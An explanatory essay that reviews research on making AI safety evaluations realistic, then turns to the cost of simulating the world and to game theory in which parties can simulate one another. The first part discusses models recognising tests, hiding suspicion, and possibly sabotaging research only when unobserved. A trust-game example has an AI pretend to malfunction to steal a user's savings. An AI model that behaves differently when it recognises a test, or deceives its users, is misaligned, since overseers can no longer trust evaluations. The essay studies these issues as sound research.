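Testers can't rely on recordings for situations that have hardly ever occurred, such as an AI researcher with an opportunity to sabotage safety work, so they have to invent them. Many use Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which a language model called the auditor plays the user and simulates the tools' responses.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) tests two ways to make simulated scenes more convincing. In one, the auditor drafts several versions of its next move, and a copy of the model under test criticises them and picks the most realistic. In the other, the model under test runs inside the real software that coding agents use, instead of an imitation.

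To measure realism, the team showed the model a simulated transcript and a real one and asked which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the simulated one half the time. The table gives the results for repeated criticism. The costs assume efficient software, and the team's own runs cost more.

| Model under test | Wins, ordinary test | Wins, with criticism | Cost per test |
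|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | $0.93 → $19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | $1.44 → $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | $1.53 → $28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | $0.83 → $24 |

The improved tests cost 18 to 29 times as much as ordinary ones. Running the team's 149 scenarios would cost about $5,000 for Opus 4.8 instead of $215, which a large developer can easily afford. A more serious problem is that the scenes drifted away from what the testers wanted to test. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for keeping to the intended test fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5, though it fell only modestly for the other models. Some conflict between realism and keeping to the test is hard to avoid, because in the most realistic scene usually nothing unusual happens. But realism also improved in the tests that stayed on course, so drift doesn't explain the whole gain.

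More realistic scenes also changed the results. Three of the models behaved in more concerning ways, while GPT-5.5 behaved better. An unrealistic test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Spending a similar amount on longer tests with more attempts uncovered more concerning behaviour, but in less believable scenes.

Using the real coding software raised the win rate from 9 to 21 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1 to 3 per cent for GPT-5.5. Combining both methods worked best for every model, but GPT-5.5 reached only 9 per cent.

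### The task or the surroundings?

A model may suspect a test because the surroundings seem fake or because the task is unusual. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They took ordinary coding tasks that staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute had given to an AI agent, and had models redo them in a simulated environment. When the models had to say which of two transcripts came from a test, most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time. But they all found the institute's sabotage scenarios more test-like than real sessions, even though these ran in the same simulator.

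For those models, the surroundings were good enough, but the task was a problem that better simulation can't solve. Models could reasonably suspect a test when given high-stakes work that few, if any, AIs yet do. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

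Ahlqvist and colleagues also recreated real coding tasks, starting from the user's first message, but got a less encouraging result with newer models. With either of their methods alone, the simulated version beat the original less than 20 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The newer models may be better at noticing flaws, or the two teams' simulations may differ in quality.

### How often do models recognise a test?

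*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) supports the first explanation. It gave 12 models 746 transcripts from tests and real use, and asked which were tests. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. Simulators therefore have to improve to stay equally convincing to newer models.

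Replaying real conversations seems to work much better than inventing scenes. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones.

These studies measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked. They don't measure simulation awareness, which is a model's stated or implied belief, right or wrong, that its surroundings are simulated. Researchers usually estimate this by counting how often a model raises the possibility unprompted. In the institute's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3 per cent of cases when it reasoned before answering, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1 per cent. Forkast reports that the safety organisation Apollo Research found a rate of 16 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 per cent for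 a version of GPT-5.5.

The falling rates are hard to interpret because a model may notice a test without mentioning it. Souly and colleagues found that the Opus preview voiced suspicion less often than Sonnet but, when asked, was slightly better at telling tests from real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also warns that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware. The model's developers compared how often it voiced suspicion in safety tests and in ordinary use, and found similar rates except in tests of attempts to get around its safeguards.

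Recognising a test spoils the result only if the model then behaves differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) names this difference and argues that testers who find one should narrow their claims. For example, they might claim only that a model rarely deceives people in recognisable tests. The paper cites training by OpenAI and Apollo that reduced covert misbehaviour but made models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models knowing they were being tested.

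### One slip against a whole world

A single inconsistency may be enough for a model to recognise that it is in a simulation, so the builder has to keep everything convincing. Coding sessions can involve hundreds of tool results. If each of 300 results has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a noticeable flaw, only about 5 per cent of sessions will be free of flaws. For 95 per cent of sessions to be flawless, the rate would have to fall to about one flaw in 5,800 results.

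Consistency also gets harder to maintain as the simulated world grows. A scene with 1,000 facts has about 500,000 pairs of facts. Most pairs are unrelated, but the simulator has to identify the ones that could conflict. A real company's records can contain mistakes, but most of them agree without extra work because they describe events that actually happened.

This helps explain why the most convincing simulations reuse so much real material. Replayed chats, in which only the last reply is new, were almost indistinguishable from real ones. Coding sessions with simulated tools but real code were nearly as convincing. Wholly invented scenes were usually judged less realistic than real ones, even after expensive improvements. The comparison is rough because the studies used different measures and models, but it suggests that builders should invent as little as they can.

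Builders have advantages too. They can rewind a scene and try again, run it many times, and limit what the model can look up. The model normally sees only one version and has no real transcript to compare it with. But rewinding can mislead the builders. If they rewind until the model stops voicing suspicion, they may end up with a version in which it is still suspicious but doesn't say so.

### Real settings look artificial too

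An oddity is good evidence of a simulation only if it is much rarer in real use than in simulations. GPT-5.2 mistook about one in 19 real ChatGPT conversations for a test, often because users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Coding sessions can be even harder to judge. When Li and colleagues had six models rate real ones, the models gave the test-like answer to about half of the questions.

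Testers therefore shouldn't try to eliminate a model's suspicion altogether. If the model is equally suspicious in tests and in real use, and for the same reasons, its behaviour in tests can still be a fair guide to its behaviour in real use.

When tests are rare, a model also can't rely much on its own suspicion that it is being tested. Suppose one in 1,000 of its conversations is a test, and it flags 99 per cent of tests and 5.4 per cent of real conversations. In a million conversations, it would flag 990 tests and about 54,000 real ones. If it treated every flagged conversation as a test, it would be wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

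## Could a whole world with people in it be simulated?

Simulating a society requires simulating many minds and the surroundings they share. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the best-known estimate of the computing power this would take. It considers whether an advanced civilisation could simulate the mental lives of everyone who has ever lived, which Bostrom calls an ancestor-simulation. The estimate supports his argument that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisation becomes able to run ancestor-simulations, almost none of those able to run them wants to, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in one.

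### Adding up every human life

Bostrom counts 100 billion people and allows each of them 50 years of 30 million seconds. He takes the cost of one brain to be between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Multiplying these figures gives:

- Brain-seconds: 10¹¹ × 50 × 3 × 10⁷ = 1.5 × 10²⁰.
- Lower total: 1.5 × 10²⁰ × 10¹⁴ = 1.5 × 10³⁴ operations.
- Upper total: 1.5 × 10²⁰ × 10¹⁷ = 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations.

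He prints a range of 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, but his own figures multiply out to 15 times as much. The error doesn't affect his argument, because the computer he has in mind, which has the mass of a large planet, performs 10⁴² operations a second. He took that rough figure from an unpublished manuscript.

Today's hardware is far slower. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Total capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and at that rate it would now equal about 50 million H100s. The table assumes that each H100-equivalent performs 6.7 × 10¹³ ordinary operations a second, the kind a brain simulation needs. Its last two rows use brain models that need more computation than Bostrom's.

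| Operations per brain per second | All human lives | Planet-sized computer | Today's AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Bostrom's lower figure) | 1.5 × 10³⁴ | 15 nanoseconds | 140,000 years |
| 10¹⁷ (Bostrom's upper figure) | 1.5 × 10³⁷ | 15 microseconds | 140 million years |
| 1.4 × 10¹⁹ (five compartments per neuron) | 2.1 × 10³⁹ | 2 milliseconds | 20 billion years |
| 10²⁵ (a hundred chemicals per compartment) | 1.5 × 10⁴⁵ | 25 minutes | 14 quadrillion years |

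If someone could build the planet-sized computer, the dispute over how much detail a brain model needs would hardly matter. Even if each brain model tracked proteins and needed 10³⁰ operations a second, the computer could simulate all of human history in about five years.

On today's chips, memory is a tighter limit than speed, although Bostrom expects memory to be no more of a constraint than speed. Storing one brain with all its synapses takes the memory of 34,000 H100s, so the world's AI chips could hold about 1,500 people at a time. Eight billion brains would need about 1.7 × 10²⁶ bits, far less than the 10⁴⁷ or so that Sandberg once estimated a realistic computer the size of Jupiter could store.

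### Filling in the world where someone looks

Bostrom's total covers only brains. He thinks simulating their surroundings would add little to it, because a person's senses take in at most about 10⁸ bits a second and the simulation only has to stop its inhabitants from noticing anything wrong. It could leave out the fine structure of the Earth's interior and store distant galaxies in a highly compressed form. When somebody was about to look through a microscope, the program would detect this from her simulated brain and generate a suitable image. If an error occurred, the simulators could edit her memory, or go back a few seconds and try again.

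Video games already work somewhat like this. Bostrom (2025) points out in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that games draw only what a player can see, and that some generate new terrain as the player reaches it. He also mentions dreams, which seem real even though a human brain produces them on its own. But dreams are weak evidence, because a dreamer rarely checks anything. A dreamer who measured the same table twice might get two different lengths and not care.

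Inhabitants with instruments check whether the details of their world are consistent. If a biologist photographs a cell and a colleague examines the same slide ten years later, the two images have to agree. Storing the first image would help, and so would generating the cell from a stored seed, as the LineShine program does with its synapses. Telescopes pose a harder problem because they record things that nobody has looked at yet. When a star explodes, astronomers search old photographs of that part of the sky to see what was there before. The simulators therefore have to settle the details whenever an instrument makes a record, even if nobody looks at it until later.

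Storing these records would take little space compared with storing the brains. All the world's digital storage in 2025 came to less than 20 zettabytes, about a thousandth of what eight billion brains would take up. Keeping the records consistent would be harder. Rewinding the simulation a few seconds wouldn't help if a historian noticed a contradiction between two photographs taken 40 years apart, although the simulators could still edit her memory.

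Unobserved details also have effects that people notice later. Bacteria in a cut can kill someone who never sees them. The simulators could choose at random who gets an infection, and nobody inside could tell. The world would then be convincing, which is mostly what Bostrom's argument requires, but it would not be accurate enough to reliably predict who would have died in the original.

Bostrom stresses that computers are an exception, because their users can check the results. He suggests simulating them down to their logic elements, and warns that they might eventually need more computation than the brains. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures H100-equivalents by peak 8-bit operations. One H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ of these a second, so 50 million perform 10²³. Simulating all the brains now alive would take 8 × 10²³ operations a second on Bostrom's lower figure. If the chips' total capacity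 keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will exceed that in just over two years, or his upper figure in a little over nine. The simulators could save effort by running the chips' programs directly instead of modelling their circuits, but they couldn't skip a calculation whose answer somebody was going to verify. The extra work would still be trivial for a planet-sized computer.

Quantum experiments might be a more serious obstacle. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of advanced technology, discusses work by Ringel and Kovrizhin on a quantum effect that would be exponentially difficult for an ordinary computer to simulate. Nature appears to produce such effects, which could be evidence that our world is not a simulation running on ordinary computers. Bostrom replies that the simulators could use quantum computers or fake the instrument readings.

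The simulators can fake a result only if the inhabitants can't check it. Suppose the inhabitants build a quantum computer and use it to find the prime factors of a random 600-digit number. Anyone can confirm the factors by multiplying them, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find them. The simulators would need their own quantum computer or a better method of factoring, or they would have to tamper with everyone who checked the answer.

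The inhabitants might also run simulated worlds themselves, whose inhabitants might do the same, and each new level would increase the computing power needed. Bostrom answers that the simulators could limit how much computing the inhabitants do, or end the simulation when it needed too much computing power.

Simulators could cut costs further by simulating only a few people in full. Bostrom calls the rest "shadow-people" and wasn't sure how much cheaper they would be to simulate. Judging by language models, they could be far cheaper, since running the 100-billion-weight model from the earlier estimate costs about 1/3,000 as much per hour as emulating a brain. But today's models are poor at imitating individual people, so a fully simulated person might begin to suspect that her friends weren't real.

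### The energy needed to simulate the Earth

By contrast, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculated how much energy it would take to simulate the universe or the Earth. He concluded that both simulations are impossible for any civilisation whose physics resembles ours.

His calculation starts from Landauer's principle, the minimum energy for erasing a bit that Carlsmith applied to the brain. A bit can be 0 or 1 before someone erases it, and afterwards it is always 0, so the memory has fewer possible states than before. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to make up for this by absorbing heat. The minimum is

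E = k T ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. That comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Vazza generously assumes 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of empty space today, which lowers it to 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules.

Next he needs the number of bits. The most information that a sphere of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold is

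I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2),

where *c* is the speed of light and *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. For the Earth, *E* includes the energy locked up in its entire mass. Multiplying the number of bits by the cost of each one gives the energy needed to set up the simulation.

| What the computer simulates | Smallest detail | Bits | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ joules |
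| Earth, in full detail | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁵² joules |
| Earth, in less detail | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ joules |

Simulating the universe would take about 10³⁰ times as much energy as the universe contains. Simulating Earth in full detail would take the energy from converting roughly the mass of a star cluster, and about as much again at every time step.

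The less detailed Earth looks almost affordable, since the Sun gives off that much energy in two minutes. Vazza chose its resolution to match the most energetic neutrinos that physicists have detected passing through the planet. But following such a neutrino takes steps of 4 × 10⁻³² seconds. Even a black hole used as a computer, the fastest kind that physics seems to allow, would need between 1.4 million and 100 million years to simulate one second. (Vazza gives the lower figure as 14 million years, but his own number of seconds works out at a tenth of that.)

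This result depends heavily on the time step. Vazza also tries a step of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, roughly the shortest interval anyone has measured directly in a laboratory. The black hole then takes between 40 seconds and about three hours, which shortens the calculation by a factor of more than 10¹¹. It would still run slower than real time and use as much power as a quasar.

The number of bits is just as open to question. The formula gives the most information a region could hold, not the amount needed to describe its contents. Vazza mentions that his earlier work described the large-scale evolution of matter in the visible universe, statistically, with about 10¹⁶ bits instead of 10¹²⁴. He doubts that a full, error-free simulation could save nearly as much. He also assumes that the computer erases its bits at every step. Reversible computers could avoid some of this erasure, though Vazza argues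 that correcting errors always requires some.

Bostrom replies that critics who assume a fully comprehensive simulation miss the point. The simulators would only have to make a neutrino detector show a plausible flash, without following the neutrino through the Earth's core. Edge and Brown (2026) answered Vazza similarly in a commentary that repeats his title. Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, which accompanied the commentary, acknowledges that Vazza considered a simulation of experiences alone. Vazza objected that keeping many people's experiences consistent would soon become as demanding as simulating the planet, at least when those people did physics experiments. Simulism says he asserted this without arguing for it. Posting on Mastodon as franco_vazza (2026), Vazza joked that the two sides could accuse each other of missing the point forever, and stood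 by his result.

Applying Vazza's energy rule to Bostrom's estimate shows how far apart the two estimates are. If each of Bostrom's 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations erases 100 bits at room temperature, simulating all human lives would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ joules, which the Sun gives off in 11 nanoseconds. Setting up Vazza's less detailed Earth takes ten billion times as much energy, even on a much colder computer. The two calculations don't conflict, because Bostrom's covers the brains and Vazza's covers the rock, water and air around them.

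Vazza is right that experiments make it harder to simulate detail only on demand, because the simulators must keep records consistent and get the results right for calculations that people can verify. Neither task requires them to track the planet's whole interior.

Vazza's limits also apply only to simulators whose universe has the same physics as ours. He tried a million random combinations of physical constants and found some that would allow the less detailed Earth to be simulated in real time on a reasonable supply of power. Those constants differ from ours by orders of magnitude.

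### Does undecidability rule it out?

Another argument for impossibility comes from logic. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) treats a final theory of physics as a finite list of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving consequences. Gödel's theorem says that any consistent system of this kind that can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Tarski showed that such a system can't define its own notion of truth, and Chaitin showed that it can't settle statements above a certain complexity. Faizal and colleagues conclude that physical reality contains truths that no algorithm can reach. They argue that the universe therefore can't be a simulation, because a simulation is an algorithm.

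Redden (2025) replies in *Provability vs. Execution* that a computer can follow rules without being able to prove everything about their results. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Whether a pattern will ever settle down is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer the question for every starting pattern, yet a laptop can work out the next step of any finite pattern. To show that the universe can't be simulated, one would have to find a physical process whose next step depends on the answer to an undecidable question, and nobody has found one.

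Redden's objection seems decisive. A computer can follow a physical system for a year without being able to determine how it will end up, so the undecidable questions that Faizal and colleagues cite, such as whether a system of many particles will settle into thermal equilibrium, don't rule out simulation. Faizal and colleagues also assume that nature contains a source of truth beyond any algorithm, which is close to assuming the conclusion. They support this assumption with the heavily disputed Lucas-Penrose argument that human mathematicians can grasp truths no computer could. Even if the full laws of physics were beyond computation, the simulators would only have to produce what the inhabitants see.

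### Planning by simulating society

An AI wouldn't need to simulate all of history to plan, but it might want to test a policy or a war on a simulated country first. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee responds to a reader who thought an AI could become superhuman in a simulated world, as chess programs did by playing against themselves, because physics also follows rules. Lee answers that a chess program practises on the real game, since chess is the same on a computer as on a wooden board. A simulated society would differ from the real one, and would probably be easier to succeed in.

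Lee gives the example of Waymo, which by 2021 had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. When he wrote, its cars crashed less often than human drivers but had trouble following directions from police officers. He argues that simulating an officer accurately would require simulating a brain. Waymo's simulator was as good as it was because the company could compare it with millions of miles of real driving.

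China couldn't do the same before invading Taiwan, because it can't hold practice invasions. It would also need facts it couldn't work out by reasoning, such as where Taiwan's troops are, which weapons Taiwan has kept secret and how well morale would hold up. Even a rocket simulator leaves out faults its designers haven't thought of, which are the most likely to destroy the rocket.

Lee is surely right that nobody could do this with emulated people any time soon. A city of a million would need 34 billion H100s, nearly 700 times the world's present stock, and the AI would have to scan and kill a million people first. But he concedes that a simulation only has to be good enough that what the AI learns in it works outside. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube, and it then solved a real one. Forecasters often need even less. A poll and a simple formula may predict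 the vote on the bus tax better than a thousand simulated voters.

A population of language models is a cheap alternative, but adding more of them doesn't make it much more accurate. Giving a model the records of a million people would cost about $60,000, at six cents each. The simulated people would all run on the same model and share its biases, which don't average out. A million of them could therefore do no better than ten random people, whose accuracy they matched in Peng's studies. The planner would do better to spend the money on asking real people.

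Simulated people are more useful for ranking options, as with Park's five experiments. An AI choosing among five advertising campaigns could simulate them all and then test the best two on real customers. Collecting real data would slow AI down for rockets and wars, as Lee expects, but an online shop can try a new price on thousands of people in an afternoon.

Planning by simulation therefore works best where individual differences average out and mistakes do little harm. A bus company can forecast next month's passenger numbers without modelling any individual passenger. But an invasion might depend on whether one general obeys an order, and the planner would have only one chance to find out.

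## What changes when one party can simulate the other?

A general who suspects that planners are simulating him may act differently. Once an agent knows that someone may predict its actions, it has reason to take that into account, so even a crude predictor can change what the agent should do.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

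Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever choice she makes. If she treats her choice as evidence about the forecast, her average payoffs are:

- One box: *p* × $1,000,000.
- Both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000.

Taking one box is better when 2*p* × 1,000,000 is more than 1,001,000, or when *p* exceeds 50.05 per cent, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough. If the opaque box could hold only $10,000, the threshold would rise to 55 per cent.

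A predictor can have a high accuracy score and still not meet this standard. Suppose 70 per cent of people take one box and the predictor always forecasts one box. It is right 70 per cent of the time, but everyone finds the million, so the agent should take both boxes. To meet the standard, one-boxers must find the million more often than two-boxers do, by more than 0.1 percentage points. Digital twins, whose answers to new questions have a correlation of about 0.2 with people's own, might well achieve that. But they work from a record of facts and opinions that the agent already knows about herself. Once she has taken these into account, her choice may give her no further evidence about what is in the box. Her choice would still be evidence if the predictor had simulated her actual reasoning.

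Causal decision theorists judge an act only by what it causes, so they recommend taking both boxes however accurate the predictor is. The money is already in place, so the player's choice can't change the probability *q* that the opaque box is full. Taking only that box yields *q* × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both yields $1,000 more, whatever *q* is.

The usual objection to taking both boxes is that people who do so end up poorer. With a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. Causal theorists answer that when a two-boxer finds the opaque box empty, it would have been empty whatever she chose, so taking it alone would have left her with nothing. Philosophers still disagree. But even a causal theorist would want to commit herself to one box before the predictor examined her, since the commitment would cause the million to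 be there. A developer who writes an AI's program before anyone simulates it is in the same position.

If the predictor works by simulation, a causal theorist may have a reason to take one box even without committing in advance. The simulated copy also sees two boxes, and its choice determines what the predictor puts in the original's opaque box. Suppose she assigns probability *s* to being the copy and cares only about what the original receives. Taking one box then gains the original $1,000,000 with probability *s* and loses $1,000 with probability 1 − *s*, so it is the better choice if *s* is more than 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent.

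This argument requires much more fidelity than the evidential one. A predictor that works from statistics doesn't contain a copy of the agent, so the agent can't be a copy inside it. Even when there is a copy, it may realise that it is one if it notices something wrong with its surroundings.

### Paying to simulate

Kovařík and colleagues study a simulator who, unlike Newcomb's predictor, has a stake in the outcome and simulates only when the result is worth the resources it takes. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share equally. If Bobble has told it to cheat, it pretends to malfunction and takes all $150,000. Alice expects Bobble to cheat, so she declines the offer.

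Bobble then shares part of the AI's code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and learn what it will do. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars.

| Alice's choice | The AI cooperates | The AI cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Walk away | Alice 0, Bobble 0 | Alice 0, Bobble 0 |
| Trust blindly | Alice 25, Bobble 25 | Alice −100, Bobble 150 |
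| Simulate, and trust only if the AI cooperates | Alice 18, Bobble 25 | Alice −7, Bobble 0 |

If Alice always simulated, Bobble would never cheat, and she would waste $7,000 each time. If she always trusted Bobble without simulating, Bobble would always cheat. Cooperation in an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, therefore requires both to randomise, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

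Let *d* be the probability that Bobble cheats and *c* the cost of simulating. Alice earns 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* on average if she trusts blindly, and 25(1 − *d*) − *c* if she simulates. Simulating saves her 100 whenever Bobble cheats, so the two are equal when 100*d* = *c*. At a cost of 7, Bobble therefore cheats 7 per cent of the time.

Let *s* now be the probability that Alice simulates. Cooperating always earns Bobble 25. Cheating earns it 150(1 − *s*), because it works only when she trusts blindly. The two payoffs are equal when 1 − *s* = 25/150 = 1/6, so she simulates with probability 5/6. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000, compared with nothing for either without simulation. She still loses her savings about 1.2 per cent of the time.

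This equilibrium disappears if simulation costs more than 20. Alice simulates only if she expects to gain at least as much as she would from blind trust, which requires *d* ≥ *c*/100. She must also expect to gain at least as much as she would from walking away, which requires 25(1 − *d*) ≥ *c*, or *d* ≤ 1 − *c*/25. Both conditions can hold only if *c*/100 ≤ 1 − *c*/25, so *c* can be at most 20. At a cost of exactly 20, Bobble cheats 20 per cent of the time and Alice's average gain is zero.

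Cheap simulation doesn't guarantee cooperation either. If Alice expects Bobble to cheat at least 72 per cent of the time, she does best to walk away even if simulating him costs only 7, and Bobble then has no reason to behave better. Kovařík and colleagues prove that when a lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, cheap enough simulation adds an equilibrium better for both sides, but the bad equilibrium can remain.

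If the programmer's fee fell from $7,000 to $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times in six, but Bobble's rate of cheating would fall from 7 to 1 per cent. Alice has to simulate at the rate that keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and cheating, and that rate depends on what Bobble earns from each, not on the fee. If cheating earned Bobble $250,000 instead of $150,000, she would simulate nine times in ten.

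### How accurate must the simulation be?

In the model, the simulation is never wrong, but we can work out how accurate it must be to deter cheating in the trust game. Suppose it correctly predicts Bobble's choice with probability *p*, whether Bobble is going to cooperate or cheat. Even if Alice simulates every time, cheating earns Bobble 150(1 − *p*) and cooperating earns it 25*p*. Cheating therefore earns more unless *p* is at least 150/175, or about 86 per cent.

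This standard is much higher than the 50.05 per cent in Newcomb's problem because the temptation is much larger. Cheating pays Bobble six times as much as cooperating, whereas the extra $1,000 in Newcomb's problem is a thousandth of the main prize. If Bobble could steal $2.5 million, the simulation would have to be right 99 per cent of the time.

Above the threshold, errors make cooperation more expensive but do not prevent it. If Alice's simulation of Bobble were 90 per cent accurate and cost $7,000, Bobble would cheat about 10 per cent of the time, and Alice would have to run the simulation 94 per cent of the time.

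### When simulation does harm

Simulation can also prevent cooperation. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, a man invites a woman to start a business that would earn each of them 100. She would keep her share in an account with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess would send him to jail, so without simulation he doesn't try and the business goes ahead. If he can simulate her choice of password, he can steal her share, which leaves him with 200 and her with −10. She expects this and turns him down, so both miss out on the 100. This happens whenever simulating her costs less than the 100 he would gain from the theft.

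In some games, the ability to simulate harms the person who has it. Suppose a buyer must choose between two offers, and a seller can make a soft demand or a hard one. The payoffs are:

| | Soft demand | Hard demand |
|---|---|---|
| Low offer | Buyer 0, seller 3 | Buyer 1, seller 2 |
| High offer | Buyer 2, seller 1 | Buyer 0, seller 0 |

Without simulation, the seller makes the soft demand, which leaves her better off whatever the buyer does. The buyer makes the high offer and gets 2. But if she knows he will simulate her and choose his best response, she can make the hard demand. He then makes the low offer, which gives him 1 and her 2, so he is worse off even if simulation is free.

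### When both sides simulate

If two programs each simulate the other before acting, neither ever finishes, because the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a fix in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's response to it and copies that response.

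Let *E* be the expected number of nested simulations when two such programs meet. With probability ε there are none. With probability 1 − ε there is one, and the simulated program then faces the same situation, so it adds another *E* on average:

*E* = (1 − ε)(1 + *E*), which gives *E* = (1 − ε)/ε.

When ε is 1 per cent, an average of 99 simulations run. The innermost program cooperates and every program above it copies that choice, so both players cooperate however deep the nesting goes.

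In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) gives the condition for this to be an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In his version, each player can take $1 or give the other $3. Both get $3 if both give and $1 if both take, but each does better by taking, whatever the other does. Against Oesterheld's program, a player who always takes gets $1, plus another $3 with probability ε, for an average of 1 + 3ε dollars. This is no better than the $3 from cooperating as long as ε is at most 2/3.

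Filan (2026), in *49*, a podcast interview with Oesterheld, objects that a very small ε wastes effort on repeating the same exchange. If a negotiation took an hour to run, an ε of 1 per cent would make it take about 100 hours, because each run has to wait for the simulation inside it to finish. But ε can usually be larger. An ε of 10 per cent requires only nine simulations on average, and a player who always takes still gets only $1.30.

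Other programs can cooperate without simulation, but they have practical drawbacks. One cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it defects if the opponent's code has even one extra space. Another cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, whereas a simulating program only needs to run its opponent. Proofs work between simple programs, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network.

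Oesterheld's original fix fails with three or more players. If each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average. When ε is 10 per cent, that average is 1.8, so the tenth level alone would contain about 357 simulations. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, so that every branch stops at the same depth. They prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't achieve every outcome available to programs that can compare each other's code.

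The agents could also watch a single simulation together. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a hypothetical device that simulates the whole encounter, including the simulated agents' use of the same device. Each request fails with a probability of, say, 1 per cent, which keeps the nesting finite. The agents see the results of all the simulations below them before they act.

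An agent that has watched 40 nested simulations can't tell whether it is real or is itself in a simulation that others are watching. If the refusal rate is 1 per cent, it should give itself only a 1 per cent chance of being real. In Oesterheld's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, taking the dollar gains it $1 if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents above it see this and stop cooperating, which costs the real agent $2. Cooperating is therefore better. This argument doesn't depend on which side of Newcomb's problem is right, because a simulated agent's choice causally affects what the real agents do.

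Cooperation can break down if the agents know the maximum number of simulations. An agent that has seen that many simulations knows it is real, so it takes the dollar. The agent one level below expects this and has no reason to cooperate either, and so on at every lower level. Any real computer can run only a limited number of simulations, so cooperation requires the agents to be uncertain about the limit. Even then, the device allows unfair equilibria as well as good ones. For example, one player could demand that the other accept being cheated whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

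### A simulated party that can roll dice

In the first trust game, Alice learns exactly what the AI will do, even if it chooses at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that she learns only the probability of each action. An outsider is in this position if they run a language model many times without knowing its random seed.

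In their version, Bob deploys a robot that can either earn Alice and Bob $20,000 each or steal $100,000 from Alice, and simulating it costs $2,000. If the robot cooperates 99 per cent of the time, Alice will still trust it after simulating it, because her average profit is positive. Bob can therefore let it steal more often, until 20*q* = 100(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability that it cooperates, which gives *q* = 100/120, or 83.3 per cent. Alice then makes no profit on average, so she can't recover the $2,000 and has no reason to simulate. She goes back to walking away, and making simulation cheaper doesn't help unless it is free.

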